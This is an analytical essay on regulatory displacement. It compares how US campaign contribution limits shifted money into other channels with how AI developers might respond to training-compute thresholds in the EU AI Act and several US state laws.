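# Does restricting one route to influence push power into others? Evidence from campaign money to AI compute rules

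## What displacement means and how to measure it

Displacement occurs when a government restricts one way of doing something and some of the activity moves to a form or place that the restriction does not cover. Extra police on one street may send drug dealers to the next. A limit on gifts to political candidates may lead donors to buy their own advertisements. Criminologists call this displacement, and climate economists call much the same thing leakage.

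Displacement has recently become a question for AI regulation too. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three US states passed laws that impose duties on developers of AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power. A developer might try to avoid these duties by training a smaller model, building on someone else's, or moving the work to a country without such a law. People disagree about how often developers will do this. They also disagree about the consequences, since a rule can shift a lot of activity and still weaken the people it restricts.

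### The displacement rate

A channel is one route by which an actor gains influence or capability. Gifts to candidates are a channel, and so are large training runs. Displacement, in the strict sense, is activity that a restriction causes to appear in another channel, and the displacement rate sets that rise against the fall in the restricted channel:

displacement rate = (B₁ − B₀) ÷ (A₀ − A₁)

Here A is activity in the restricted channel and B is activity in all the others. The subscript 1 marks what happens with the rule in place, and 0 marks what would have happened over the same period without it, which is not the same as what happened the year before.

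A displacement rate of 0 means that the activity stops, and donors keep the money they can no longer give. At a rate of 0.4, for every $100 in gifts that the rule prevents, $40 goes elsewhere in politics and $60 leaves politics. At a rate of 1, all of the money goes elsewhere in politics, so the total doesn't change.

Displacement rates above 1 can arise in at least two ways. The new route may be less efficient, so an actor who wants the same result has to put in more. Or the rule may prompt people to build new organisations, which then raise money that nobody would otherwise have given.

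The rate can also be negative, when activity elsewhere falls along with the restricted kind. This happens when one activity depends on the other. For example, a developer has no reason to carry out small test runs for a large training run that will never happen. Criminologists call the benign version, in which a patrol on one street also reduces crime on the streets around it, a "diffusion of benefits."

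### Activity moved and power kept

The rate counts activity but doesn't measure how much that activity achieves after it moves. A small invented example shows how much the two can differ.

Suppose an actor has 100 units to spend on two channels, a and b, and that its influence equals 10√a + 8√b. The square roots represent diminishing returns (the hundredth advertisement wins over fewer people than the first), and the larger number in front of √a means that a produces more influence than b for the same spending. Without restrictions, the actor does best by spending about 61 on a and 39 on b, because one more unit would then add the same influence in either channel. Now suppose a law caps spending on a at 25.

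| Case | Spent on a | Spent on b | Displacement rate | Influence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 61 | 39 | – | 128 | – |
| Cap, nothing moves | 25 | 39 | 0 | 100 | −22% |
| Cap, half moves | 25 | 57 | 0.5 | 110 | −14% |
| Cap, all of it moves | 25 | 75 | 1 | 119 | −7% |
| Cap, actor adds money until it is as strong as before | 25 | 95 | 1.6 | 128 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the actor moves every unit that the law pushed out of a into b, but still loses 7% of its influence. Someone who tracked only the money would wrongly conclude that the cap had done nothing. To recover the lost influence, the actor would have to add about 20 units of new money, as in the last row.

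We should expect an actor that was choosing sensibly to lose some influence even under full displacement, because it had already picked the best split it could find and a forced change cannot make it stronger. The size of the loss depends almost entirely on how good the second channel is. If the coefficient on √b is 10 instead of 8, so that the channels are equally good, the same cap reduces the actor's influence by about 3%. If the coefficient is 3, the loss is 27%, even though the displacement rate is 1 in both cases.

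The example leaves out cheating and rivalry, which both matter in practice. With a held at 25 and b at 75, one more unit in a would be worth more than twice as much as one more unit in b, so the actor still has a strong reason to disguise spending of the first kind as spending of the second. Rivalry matters because influence over an election, or a lead in AI, depends largely on standing relative to others. A cap that takes 7% from every contender leaves their relative positions unchanged, but if only some of them have a usable second channel, the cap moves power toward them even while it reduces the total.

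### Why the rate is hard to measure

Two of the four quantities in the formula, A₀ and B₀, are counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate them. Simply using last year's figures can give badly wrong estimates.

In an invented example, gifts to candidates fall from 100 to 60 after a new limit, while outside spending rises from 50 to 90. A simple before-and-after comparison gives a displacement rate of 40 ÷ 40, or 1. But suppose all political spending was growing, and without the limit gifts would have reached 120 and outside spending 80. Then the limit cut gifts by 60 and added only 10 to outside spending, so the true rate is 10 ÷ 60, or about 0.17. Campaign spending and AI training have both grown fast for years, so this error is a real risk in both fields, and it usually makes displacement look larger than it is.

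The usual remedy is to compare states that passed a limit with similar states that did not, or to compare states that passed limits at different dates. A national rule leaves no such comparison group within the country. The EU's AI law leaves almost none, because it covers every company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

Hidden channels bias the estimate the other way, because activity that nobody reports counts as zero and the measured rate comes out too low. The actors with the most reason to hide are often the ones who moved. The problem is acute for AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the rules of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on computing figures that developers report themselves. None had an independent technical way to check that the figures were right or that developers had disclosed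 every relevant training run. Nor could any rule out that a developer had evaded a limit by spreading a run across reporting boundaries.

Measuring displacement also requires a common unit. Campaign money is the easier case because both channels can be measured in dollars. An AI developer, however, might give up a large training run and instead train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. A count of arithmetic operations would show mostly the drop in computation, even if the small model turned out nearly as capable.

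Bunching, an excess of cases just below a legal threshold, is a sign of adjustment that researchers can detect without a comparison group. Suppose firms with 50 employees face a duty that firms with 49 do not. If the register lists far more firms with 49 employees than the numbers of firms at nearby sizes would predict, some firms are staying small, or claiming to be small, because of the rule. To measure the excess, researchers fit a smooth curve to the cases well away from the threshold, use it to estimate how many cases should fall just below the threshold, and compare that estimate with the actual count.

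The method needs many cases, but developers train few very large AI models each year. When data are self-reported, it cannot distinguish changes in behavior from changes in reporting. It also shows only that some actors stopped short of the threshold, not where the rest of their effort went or how much power they gave up.

### Campaign money in the United States

US campaign finance has the longest record of argument about displacement, mostly over the distinction between giving and spending that the Supreme Court drew in 1976. In 1974 Congress had amended the Federal Election Campaign Act to limit both what people could give to candidates and what campaigns and others could spend. In its ruling of 30 January 1976, the Court kept the limits on giving, according to the *Buckley v. Valeo* summary by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these laws, but struck down most of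 the limits on spending. The Center for Public Integrity's *Buckley v. Valeo* page lists the limits the Court struck down: those on spending by candidates' campaigns (except for presidential candidates who accept public funding), on candidates' use of their own money, and on spending by outsiders who do not coordinate with a candidate. The Court held that limits on spending restrict political expression at the heart of the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

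So the law restricted one channel and left a related one unlimited. A few terms describe the practices that developed around that gap.

A contribution is a gift to a candidate, a party or a political committee, and federal law limits its size. For 2025–2026, an individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). The primary and the general election count separately, so the total is $7,000. The limit for gifts to a national party committee is $44,300 a year.

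An independent expenditure is spending for or against a candidate that the spender does not coordinate with any campaign, and it has no limit. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts, provided that it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate with them. The FEC notes that the unlimited contributions it takes can include money from corporations and labour unions. A donor with $1 million to spend on one Senate candidate can therefore give $7,000 directly to the candidate and most or all of the remaining $993,000 to a super PAC.

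Soft money, an earlier outlet, was money given to political parties outside the federal contribution limits. For years the parties could accept it in any amount. Congress banned the national parties from taking it in 2002, and the ban is now one of the main test cases for displacement.

A coordinated expenditure is money that a party spends in consultation with its own candidate. Until recently, federal law capped this spending because of a theory about displacement. A donor who had reached the limit on gifts to a candidate might give much more to the party, which could then spend the money as the candidate wished. The Supreme Court accepted that reasoning in 2001.

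On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed its position and struck down the cap on coordinated party spending. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the majority held that other rules already guard against donors using a party to route money to candidates: the limits on gifts to candidates, the earmarking rule that treats money routed through a party to a named candidate as a gift to that candidate, and the duty to disclose. Studies that use data from before mid-2026 therefore describe a system that had the cap in addition to these rules, which remain in force.

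### Training compute and the laws that use it

The AI laws set their thresholds by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored with a movable decimal point. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with the total, would be the car's speed.

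Anyone who knows two facts about an ordinary language model can estimate its training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

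Llama 3.1 405B, which the US company Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training compute at 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. To keep a model of that size below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Meta would have had to stop at about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the text it used. The estimate is rough and leaves out work outside the main run, such as later rounds of training, which a law may or may not count.

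A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Pistillo and colleagues argue for using it to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Developers can estimate compute before training and others can check it afterwards, and a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Pistillo and colleagues concede that compute is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be, and that better algorithms can reduce the compute needed to train a capable model.

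The first such threshold came in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. No federal threshold has replaced it, and the current thresholds come from the EU and three US states.

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of when its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The provider can contest the presumption in the same notice by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate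 a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, so training just under 10^25 FLOP does not guarantee that a developer avoids the classification. A much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, which brings lighter duties such as documentation and a copyright policy.

The California, New York and Illinois laws share much of their wording, and all three define a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations (AGORA's archive copy of the California act, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). They also reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out when each law takes effect.

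| Law | Line | Main duties above the line | When they apply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission; test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | European Commission |
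| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Since 1 January 2026 | AGORA, DLA Piper |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Framework and transparency reports as in California; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement with the state | From 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate, DLA Piper |
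| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Transparency reports, 72-hour incident reports and a disclosure statement; later a framework and a yearly independent audit | From 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |

Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, falls between the two thresholds, at nearly four times the European one but well below the American one. The thresholds may also change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it despite requests from experts and governments. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the threshold as under review. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year,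 starting by 1 January 2027, whether the state should update its definitions.

The laws in the table all set thresholds, not caps. A compute cap would forbid training above some amount, as certain proposed treaties would. Under these laws, a developer may train a model of any size if it does the paperwork, runs the tests and pays for the audits. New York and Illinois come nearest to a prohibition, since a large developer there may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. Penalties for failing to comply can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million in the EU (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and in New York $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

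The limit on gifts to candidates, by contrast, is a true cap. No filing or fee allows a donor to give $4,000 when the limit is $3,500. This makes campaign money an imperfect guide to AI, because a cap pushes everyone who wanted to exceed it toward other routes, while a threshold pushes only those for whom crossing it isn't worth the added duties.

The two-channel example shows how a threshold differs from a cap. Suppose the cap of 25 on channel a becomes a threshold that the actor can exceed for a fixed compliance cost. If that cost is 3 units, the actor can spend the remaining 97 as it likes and end with influence of 126, compared with 119 if it stays under the threshold. It therefore has no reason to move spending out of a to avoid the rule. Staying under the threshold is better only if compliance costs more than about 13 of the actor's 100 units.

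## The view that restricted power finds another route

The hydraulic view holds that restricted money or power flows elsewhere and does not shrink. Its best-known statement is *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (1999), by the election-law professors Samuel Issacharoff and Pamela Karlan. They argue that political money, like water, "has to go somewhere" and is part of a wider system. A barrier in one place therefore raises the level in another, and someone who studies only the barrier will not see where the money goes next.

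### The argument in three premises

Their case for displacement depends on three premises:

1. People want influence as much after the rule as before it.
2. At least one other channel stays open.
3. That channel is a close substitute for the restricted one.

Issacharoff and Karlan argue that if money decides elections, as reformers think, people with money will keep trying to use it under any set of rules. The more strongly reformers believe in the power of money, the more reason they have to limit it, but the harder they should expect donors to work at getting around the limit.

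Another channel stays open in the United States largely because of the First Amendment. If Congress limits what candidates can raise, donors can give to the parties. If it limits the parties too, donors can fund political action committees and independent groups. If it restricts those groups' advertising, newspaper and television owners can still favour a candidate in their coverage, and a business lobby or a union federation can start a newspaper. Each new restriction brings the government closer to regulating the press.

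The claim that the channels are close substitutes depends mostly on television. Campaigns in the 1990s spent much of their money on television advertising, and a party or an outside group can buy nearly the same advertisement as a candidate. In 1998 Senator Russell Feingold of Wisconsin, a leading advocate of campaign finance limits, voluntarily kept his re-election campaign within tight limits. When his poll numbers began to fall, the national Democratic Party and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, ran a strong media campaign for him. Issacharoff and Karlan think this helped save his seat.

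Issacharoff and Karlan concede that many donors would rather not spend independently. An outside advertisement can annoy the candidate it supports, who has lost some control of the campaign, and it will certainly annoy the opponent, who may win. Donors who want friends in office often give to both sides instead. But Issacharoff and Karlan call this "truly only reluctance" and argue that donors overcome it once direct contributions are restricted. They cite a steep rise in independent spending in Wisconsin after contribution limits took effect there, though a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the rise the limits caused.

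### Constant fundraising

Limits on gifts also lead candidates to spend more time raising money. The Supreme Court's 1976 ruling let candidates spend as much as they could raise but kept the limits on each gift. Issacharoff and Karlan compare the result to a starving man who may visit a buffet as often as he likes but must eat with a thimble-sized spoon, and so thinks only about food.

Under the current limit of $3,500 per election, a Senate candidate who wants $10 million for the general election needs nearly 2,900 people to give the maximum. With a limit of $35,000, the candidate would need fewer than 300. Former congressman Bob Edgar, whom Issacharoff and Karlan quote, said that he and his staff spent 80% of their time on fundraising. Rich candidates can avoid this problem because they can spend their own money without limit.

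The account persuasively explains why small gifts take more time to collect, but its suggestion that larger gifts would free up candidates' time is less convincing. If the demand for money really has no limit, a candidate who reaches $10 million by March will go on to raise $20 million, especially if the opponent is doing the same.

### Less accountable hands

Issacharoff and Karlan worry even more about who receives the displaced money. A candidate has to take positions on many issues and win more votes than anyone else, and a party has to do this in many places at once, so both have reasons to resist a donor's more extreme demands. A group that campaigns on one issue has no such reason, and it raises money more easily by stressing that issue and attacking opponents. A Wisconsin state commission, which they cite at length, described a two-tier system in which candidates and parties worked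 under tight rules while interest groups ran what were plainly election advertisements without disclosing who paid for them.

This part of the argument does not need all the money to move. Suppose a dollar spent by an outside group does h times as much harm as a dollar given to a candidate. A limit then does more harm than good whenever

displacement rate × h > 1

At a displacement rate of 0.4, outside money would have to be more than 2.5 times as harmful. Issacharoff and Karlan give reasons to think h is above 1, but they do not estimate it.

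They also predict that if money did lose influence, other resources would gain it. Politicians would court people who can deliver blocs of votes. Free time and eloquence would count for more, which would favour retirees and academics over factory workers. This is a reasonable prediction, but it differs from the claim that donors keep their power by another route. If a donor loses influence to a professor, the limit has done part of what its supporters wanted.

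Frequent evasion does not have to count against limits. Ansari (2016), in *Judicial Standards for the Anti Circumvention Rationale in Campaign Finance*, cites Issacharoff and Karlan but draws the opposite lesson, that the limits need rules against evasion to work at all because donors so often route money through intermediaries.

### Lifting a limit to draw money back

If limits push money out of a channel, lifting them should draw it back, an idea sometimes called reverse hydraulics. Issacharoff and Karlan proposed removing the caps on gifts to candidates and parties and requiring immediate online disclosure. They even suggested letting people give a party up to $10,000 anonymously, hoping to attract donors away from single-issue groups.

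Chief Justice John Roberts similarly suggested in *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014) that the cap on one person's total gifts to candidates and committees might have been pushing money toward groups that do not have to disclose their donors. The Supreme Court struck down the cap in that case. *The CEO and the Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Deregulation* (Haan, 2014) reports that the cap had been $123,200 per two-year election cycle. Without it, a donor could give as much as $3.6 million by supporting many candidates and committees, within the limit for each.

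Haan, a law professor, doubts that the money will come back, because some donors chose those groups for their secrecy. Haan reports that 31,385 people supplied more than a quarter of the money in the 2012 federal elections. Nearly 5,700 of them, or about 18%, appeared in the disclosure forms as chief executives, owners or similar. In April 2014 Brendan Eich resigned after two weeks as chief executive of Mozilla, the software company, in a controversy over $1,000 he had given six years earlier to a ballot measure against same-sex marriage. One resignation does not show how other executives will behave, but it gives them a reason to keep their donations secret however high the contribution limits go.

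In June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the cap on coordinated party spending, which provides a new test of reverse hydraulics. If the idea is right, parties should spend more in coordination with their candidates, and outside groups should spend less than they would have with the cap in place. A rise in party spending alone would not be enough evidence, since the parties might have raised more money.

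### The same argument about AI

The AI version of this view dates from 2024, when President Biden's reporting order was still in force and the EU had just adopted its AI Act. That July, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." Sara Hooker was then head of research at Cohere, a Canadian AI company.

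Hooker mainly argues that training compute is a poor and worsening guide to what a model can do. Developers can improve a model through better data, through distillation, or by letting it do more computation when it answers a question, and a count of training operations misses much of this. She cites an estimate that some techniques applied after the main training run bring gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times as much training compute. On one public leaderboard, the best score of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

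Hooker also points to small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and beats Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. That comparison somewhat overstates her case, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, so Llama took about a fifth of Falcon's training compute with less than a twentieth of its parameters. Both models fall well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

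Hooker also argues that developers could deliberately avoid a threshold. She cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Biden's order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total, and the model might still have dangerous biological abilities.

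She proposed keeping a threshold but adjusting it each year to cover the top 5–10% of models, ranked by an index of several risk measures. This threshold would be harder to escape because it would fall if every developer trained smaller models.

Dean Ball, a US policy writer, made a related case later in 2024 in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He argues that any fixed threshold soon covers start-ups because computing gets cheaper. If lawmakers raise it to exempt them, he argues, more capable models fall below it because developers learn to do more with each operation. Ball notes that 18 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, which he puts at 1.8 trillion parameters, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

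Ball's newer worry was decentralized training, which spreads one training run over several data centres. US officials had proposed that data centres check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model. A developer could avoid the check by splitting the run into three or four parts, each too small to trigger it. Ball admitted that this might never work at the largest scale, because the sites must constantly exchange updates and distance slows the exchange. But almost everyone in the field had reasons to make it work, from companies short of electricity to Chinese laboratories short of chips. He feared that, as in the war on drugs, attempts at control would drive the activity out of sight.

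The EU and state laws count all the computation that goes into a model, so a developer who splits a run across five data centres owes the same duties as one who uses a single site. But splitting the run makes it harder for anyone else to detect.

Much of what Hooker and Ball describe is also not displacement in the strict sense. If small models improve because researchers find better methods, the threshold loses its value, but the models would have improved without any law. LawAI, a legal research institute, accepts that any threshold will become obsolete and concludes that governments should make thresholds easy to update. Updating addresses obsolescence but does little about a developer who deliberately stays just under the current threshold.

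Both have since gone further. Ball has proposed attaching duties to AI companies instead of to individual models. Hooker extended her case in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, and in February 2026 she announced $50 million in funding for Adaption Labs, a company that bets on efficient learning over size, so she now has a commercial interest in being right. According to Observer's *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.’s Conventional Wisdom* (2026), she expected no leading laboratory to quadruple the size of its model within a year. She said that same month that "scaling laws are broken now," in The Indian Express' *Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (2026).

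Later evidence supports her 2024 argument better than her claim that scaling is finished. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) concludes that extra computation at the time of use has probably sped up AI progress, which fits the point that training compute doesn't capture important gains. But *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) notes that many better methods help large runs far more than small ones. In its hypothetical example, one design makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP 4 times as efficient. If that pattern is common, a much smaller run is a poor substitute for a large one. However, a developer who stops just below a threshold gives up very little.

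### Does the money have to go somewhere?

Issacharoff and Karlan give good reasons to think that donors will still want influence when one route is restricted, but they assert, rather than show, that the money must reappear elsewhere in politics. The total amount of political money can fall, because a donor who cannot give to a candidate can spend the money on something unrelated to politics.

The two-channel example from the previous section assumed that the actor could use its 100 units only to seek influence. Suppose instead that the actor can keep its money, and values each unit it keeps as much as 0.64 units of influence. Without a rule, it still spends 61 on a and 39 on b, because beyond those amounts another unit in either channel would add less than 0.64. If a rule caps a at 25, another unit in b still adds less than 0.64, so the actor leaves b at 39 and keeps the other 36 units.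 The displacement rate is 0, even though the actor wants influence as much as before and channel b is unrestricted.

In this version, the actor moves money to b only if losing a makes b more valuable, which happens when both channels buy the same thing. If a and b pay for identical television advertisements at the same price, the actor will buy through b whatever it can no longer buy through a, and the displacement rate is 1. The argument therefore depends heavily on how closely the channels substitute for each other, which will differ between a donor who wants advertisements on the air and one who wants a senator's gratitude.

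The theory also needs to specify where restricted power will go. In 1998 Jesse Ventura, a former professional wrestler, won the governorship of Minnesota under strong spending limits and, by Issacharoff and Karlan's own account, with no independent spending in the race. The displaced money apparently did not turn up. They treat the result as a lesson to well-funded groups to spend independently next time, and perhaps those groups would. But if Feingold's race supports the theory because outside money arrived, and Ventura's supports it because outside money will arrive later, it is hard to see what result would count against it. Haan stretches the idea further by treating consumer boycotts as a hydraulic effect of looser campaign finance rules. If boycotts count, almost any later political activity could be displaced power.

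Issacharoff and Karlan did say where restricted money would go, first to parties and then to political action committees and independent groups, more than a decade before super PACs became important. But super PACs grew after courts removed limits on outside spending in 2010, so their growth does not show how much money the limits on contributions had displaced.

The premise that demand survives can also fail because some donors may never have wanted to give. A company might donate every year because the chair of the committee that oversees its industry keeps calling. A limit would give that company a welcome excuse to stop, and it would not look for another way to spend the money. Issacharoff and Karlan's own evidence is consistent with such donors, since they describe candidates who ask for money all day and contributors who give to both sides. The endless demand in their account of fundraising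 is the candidates' demand for money, but their displacement argument depends on a lasting demand among donors for influence.

Their best reply is that the candidate still needs money, too. The committee chair can hint that a friendly party or outside group would welcome support, and a company that was afraid to refuse before may still be afraid. This works better if the chair can find out who gave, and the immediate disclosure that Issacharoff and Karlan recommend would make that easier.

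## The view that limits hold because the other routes are worse

Defenders of limits usually concede that some activity moves to other routes, but they point out that those routes were often open all along. If donors who could have bought their own advertisements gave to parties instead, they presumably got something from the parties that an advertisement would not have given them, and a limit takes that away.

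### What an actor's own choice reveals

In the two-channel example, the actor lost influence even though it moved every unit to channel B. The same is true of any actor that preferred channel A when both were open, because a limit only removes options.

The actor loses influence, but how much depends on how strict the limit is. In the example, a cap of 55 instead of 25 would force the actor to move only 6 units, a sixth as many, and would reduce its influence by about 0.2% instead of 7%. The actor loses little by moving the first units because they are almost as effective elsewhere. A limit set just below an actor's current use of a route will therefore barely weaken it.

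The example also assumes that the actor can switch routes for free. Suppose instead that 90 donors would each give a party $20,000 and ten would each give $500,000. After a ban, anyone who wants to keep spending must set up an organisation, which costs $50,000. The 90 smaller donors drop out and the ten larger ones switch. About 74% of the money moves to the new route, even though 90% of the donors have stopped giving, and a tenth of the money that moves pays for lawyers and staff.

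The cost of switching to another route reduces displacement, but it can also mean that only the richest donors keep giving. The ten large donors supplied 74% of the money before the ban and supply all of it afterwards. Some of the other donors may return once somebody sets up a group that will accept their money.

### Soft money and the leaky hose

Some defenders of the 2002 ban on soft money reasoned this way. The political scientists Krasno and Sorauf (2003), in *Evaluating the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act (BCRA)*, supported the law as expert witnesses when opponents challenged it in court. Besides banning soft money, the law brought many "issue ads" under federal rules. These ads praised or attacked a candidate but had avoided federal limits by not explicitly asking for a vote.

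Krasno and Sorauf accept the comparison between money and water, but note that even a leaky garden hose directs the flow, and that people patch hoses. They also accept that activity moves from more regulated places to less regulated ones, and they expected Congress to have to repair the law repeatedly.

Krasno and Sorauf explain why donors and parties liked soft money so much. A party could find one donor of $100,000 more easily and cheaply than a hundred donors of $1,000. (Krasno and Sorauf write "one thousand," which overstates the number of small donors tenfold.) Companies and unions could give soft money from their own treasuries, which they could not do with regulated contributions. The 800 largest soft money donors gave an average of $375,000 in 1999–2000, more than nine times what an individual could give a party in regulated money over two years.

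Large gifts also brought donors into contact with powerful people, which paying for an independent advertisement does not do. A former director of the Democratic Party's Senate campaign committee said that a donor who wanted to get to know members of Congress would do better to write the committee one cheque for $15,000 than to give fifteen senators and candidates $1,000 each.

Some evidence, however, supports Issacharoff and Karlan's claim that an outside group's advertisement is a close substitute for a candidate's own. Krasno and Sorauf cite a survey in which the political scientist David Magleby showed 2,035 people advertisements from the 2000 election. At least 85% recognised the issue ads by parties and interest groups as attempts to win votes, and between 38% and 48% thought a candidate had paid for them.

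Soft money and issue ads also reinforced each other. National parties' soft money rose from $86.1 million in 1991–92 to $495.1 million in 1999–2000. Krasno and Sorauf attribute the rise largely to the parties' discovery in 1995 that soft money could pay for issue ads promoting their candidates. If they are right, restricting the ads would also reduce the demand for soft money, and parties would not need to replace all of the money through other routes.

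Krasno and Sorauf also predicted that the ban might strengthen the parties, calling it a form of "tough love." State parties had spent just under $20 million of $520 million in soft money on grassroots work between 1992 and 1998. They hoped that without soft money, parties would recruit volunteers and seek more small donations.

This prediction fits badly with the argument from choice. An actor that becomes stronger when it loses an option must have been choosing badly before. Krasno and Sorauf's explanation is that candidates, who care about the next election, largely controlled how parties spent their money. That is plausible, but it means we cannot always treat an organisation as a single actor choosing what is best for itself. They also made the prediction before any federal election had taken place under the ban.

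### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a similar case for AI, as do Pistillo and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, co-wrote both, so neither independently confirms the other.

Heim and Koessler argue that developers cannot easily escape a compute threshold because, with a given design and training method, using less compute produces a less capable model. A threshold based on test scores would be easier to escape, because a developer could train a model to do badly on the test while keeping the dangerous ability. Heim and Koessler regard better algorithms as ordinary progress, not evasion.

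Compute is easy to estimate in advance, and outsiders can check it because it depends on how many chips a developer used and for how long. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A run of 10^25 operations would occupy about 1,000 of these chips for a year, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they could help check a developer's figures without seeing the model.

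Heim and Koessler explain that compute is only a rough guide to danger because its link to risk is indirect. In their account, compute correlates with how well a model predicts data, prediction with abilities, and abilities with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected the steps, compute would correlate with risk at only about 0.5.

They therefore want a threshold to work as a first filter. A developer that crosses it should have to notify the government and test the model, and the results should mostly determine which safeguards the developer needs. If the tests show little risk, the developer should be able to drop earlier precautions. The EU already takes a similar approach to online platforms, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create for society.

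A filter can do this job even if it misses some cases. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, ten of them are dangerous, and a regulator can test 20. If the regulator picks at random, it will find a dangerous model about once every five years. If it instead tests the 20 models above a compute threshold, and seven of those are dangerous, it will miss three a year but find 35 times as many as it would by picking at random.

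Testing every model instead of using a compute threshold would be expensive, and *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that it would hurt start-ups most. But a threshold saves work only while few models cross it, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

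### Why a developer might not want to stay small

A developer who trains a smaller model to avoid paperwork may fall behind its rivals. Heim and Koessler report that the compute behind leading models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If that continued, a developer who stopped at the threshold while its rivals kept up with the trend would use a quarter of their compute after one year and a sixteenth after two. Its disadvantage would grow each year, while the paperwork it avoided would stay roughly the same.

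Better methods do not necessarily close the gap between small and large developers, because the largest developers can use them too. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, note that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Such savings let small developers reproduce existing abilities, while the biggest spenders use them to reach new ones. In direct competition, such as trading, a slightly better model may take most of the rewards.

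Recent research broadly supports the claim that compute matters most at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concludes that advances at the frontier come mainly from more training compute, while technical progress has its largest effects below it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that developers who kept scaling up became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while those who stayed small gained far less.

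Dean Ball objects in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that compute is a cost, which companies already want to reduce. Banks, by contrast, generally want to grow, so a rule based on a bank's size works against that goal. On this view, a compute threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute.

Ball is right that developers have an incentive to waste less compute, but that doesn't mean they want to use less in total. A laboratory that halves the compute a run needs can use the savings to train a larger model. And if developers already look hard for savings, they have probably found the easy ones, so getting under a threshold will usually mean training a less capable model.

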